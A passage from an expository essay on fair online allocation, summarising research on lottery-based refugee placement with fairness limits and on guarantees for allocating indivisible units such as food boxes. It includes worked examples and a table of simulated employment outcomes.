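En and colleagues avoid this impossibility result by making stronger assumptions about arrivals and guaranteeing less. In their model, each family's type is drawn independently from the same distribution. The agency does not know this distribution, but it knows the number and sizes of the batches in advance. It may leave families unplaced, and it has to be fair only within each batch.

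Each week, their algorithm finds the fair lotteries with the highest expected employment after subtracting the shadow prices of the homes, then draws the placements. It raises a location's price if the week's lotteries used more than their share of homes there, and lowers it if they used less. Compared with the best fair plan made with all arrivals known in advance, the total shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the number of weeks, so the average weekly shortfall shrinks towards zero.

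They also proved a limit on how much fairness can reduce the best achievable result. If γ is ½ and each family uses at most one unit of any resource, the best fair plan achieves at least a certain fraction of the best unrestricted result. That fraction is three eighths or half the minimum distance between families with different resource needs, whichever is smaller. They extended the result to stricter rules by scaling down everyone's chances, so the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/γ.

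That minimum distance matters because En and colleagues require families who use different resources to count as different, even when their prospects are identical. One of their examples, adapted here to homes and interpreters, shows why. There are 50 homes in a city, where every family would find work, and 50 in a town, where half would. Fifty families would need an interpreter in the city and 50 would not, but there are only ten interpreters. Families who need one therefore have an average chance of finding work of at most 0.6, with ten in the city and 40 in the town. If the distance between the two kinds of family is 0, families who don't need one can't average more than 0.6 either. In the plan En and colleagues describe, 15 of them get no home while 15 homes in the city stay empty. Setting the distance at 0.3 lets the agency house everyone and raises the number who find work from 60 to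 75.

The empty homes would help nobody, so the second plan is clearly better. But as with ability to pay, the gap would disappear if there were enough money for interpreters. The agency could therefore keep the distance at 0 and report the gap of 0.3 as unfairness it accepted to avoid leaving homes empty.

En and colleagues tested their algorithm on survey data from 3,674 refugee households in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia. A model estimated each household's chance of having someone in work at each of six sites. The table gives the expected number of households with someone in work.

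| Largest permitted gap between two households | All arrivals known in advance | Households placed as they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2,679 | 2,584 |
| Twice their distance (γ = 0.5) | 2,673 | 2,396 |
| Their distance (γ = 1) | 2,647 | 2,376 |
| Half their distance (γ = 2) | 2,450 | 2,234 |
| A quarter of their distance (γ = 4) | 1,974 | 1,946 |

When all arrivals are known in advance, the fairness rule at γ = 1 lowers employment by about 1 per cent. When the algorithm places households as they arrive, employment is 8 per cent lower than under the existing algorithm, which has no fairness rule. About nine tenths of that loss appears even under the loosest fairness limit, which hardly restricts the best plan, so part of the loss probably comes from how the new algorithm manages capacity. For example, if a week's draw needs more homes than remain, it leaves the whole batch unplaced.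 A real agency would not have to copy this simplification.

The existing algorithm exceeded the γ = 1 limit for about a quarter of the pairs of households in the same batch, and left many households with almost no chance of finding work. The new algorithm avoided the worst outcomes, but its guarantee does not cover two identical families who arrive in different weeks, because the shadow prices may have changed.

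Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deal with timing more directly in *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units*. An allocator has K units, such as food boxes, and receives at most one request per period. It knows in advance how likely each kind of request is in each period. The aim is to give every group at least a share α of its expected demand, or less for groups with lower priority. Let R be total expected demand, weighted by priority, divided by supply. They proved that the largest α an allocator can guarantee for every pattern of arrivals is 1/(1 + R), which is one half when weighted expected demand equals supply.

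The formula follows from the need to keep enough units for the last request. Suppose all groups have equal priority. If the allocator meets a share α of all demand, it uses αRK units on average and has K(1 − αR) left. The last request may be for all K units, and the allocator can meet a share α of it only if α ≤ 1 − αR, which gives α ≤ 1/(1 + R). The allocator has to keep enough units for this request even if it is so unlikely that it adds almost nothing to R.

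If stock remains, the policy is more likely to accept a later request than an early one, which offsets the risk that stock runs out before the later request arrives. Suppose there is one home, and one family is certain to come in each of two weeks, so R is 2. The policy offers the home to the first family with probability 1/3. If the home is still free, it offers it to the second with probability 1/2. Each family therefore has a 1/3 chance, whichever week it comes. The home stays empty a third of the time, although a rule designed for just this case could give each family a 1/2 chance.

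If the pattern of requests is the same in every period, Averbakh and colleagues can guarantee at least (1 − e^−R)/R, which is 63 per cent when R is 1. Their method for this case fills requests in order of arrival from randomly placed blocks of stock. It is fair to groups because each group is equally likely to come early, but it no longer protects an individual who comes late.

Both guarantees also require that the allocator be able to meet part of a request. Averbakh and colleagues proved that an allocator cannot match these guarantees if it must meet each request in full or refuse it. Refugee placement has this restriction because an agency cannot reasonably house only some members of a family, whereas a food bank can give three boxes to someone who asks for five.

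### Equal chances and equal results

The two papers on placement over time guarantee equal treatment in expectation because equal results are often impossible. If two identical families need the only available home, their results can be equal only if the home stays empty.

Whether two families have equal chances depends on when one measures them. If the agency serves whoever comes first, and either family is equally likely to do so, each has a chance of 1/2 before they set out. Once both have arrived, the first family's chance is 1 and the other's is 0. If the agency instead waits for both and then draws lots, their chances are still equal after they arrive. The lottery is safer because it stays fair even if one family had better information or a faster route. But the agency can hold it only among families who are waiting at the same time, which is why En and colleagues' promise applies only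 within each weekly batch.

Repeating a decision that gives groups equal chances can produce roughly equal results for them. If a food bank follows the same fair policy every day, each group will receive close to its promised share over many days. Averbakh and colleagues warn that results must be averaged correctly across days. Suppose a group needs 100 boxes on one day in a hundred and nothing on the others, and the food bank never serves it. If an auditor scores each day separately and counts days without demand as fully served, the group scores 99 per cent. The correct score is zero, because it should be the total number of boxes the group received divided by the total it needed.

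A refugee family is usually placed only once, so families who lose the lottery don't get another chance in a later one. In the example with the capital and the remote town, every family has about the same chance of work before the draw, but afterwards half have a 70 per cent chance and the other half about 30 per cent. The agency could reduce that difference by helping families in the town to find jobs. Raising their chance of work by 10 percentage points would put about 250 more families in work, roughly ten times as many as the lottery keeps out of work.
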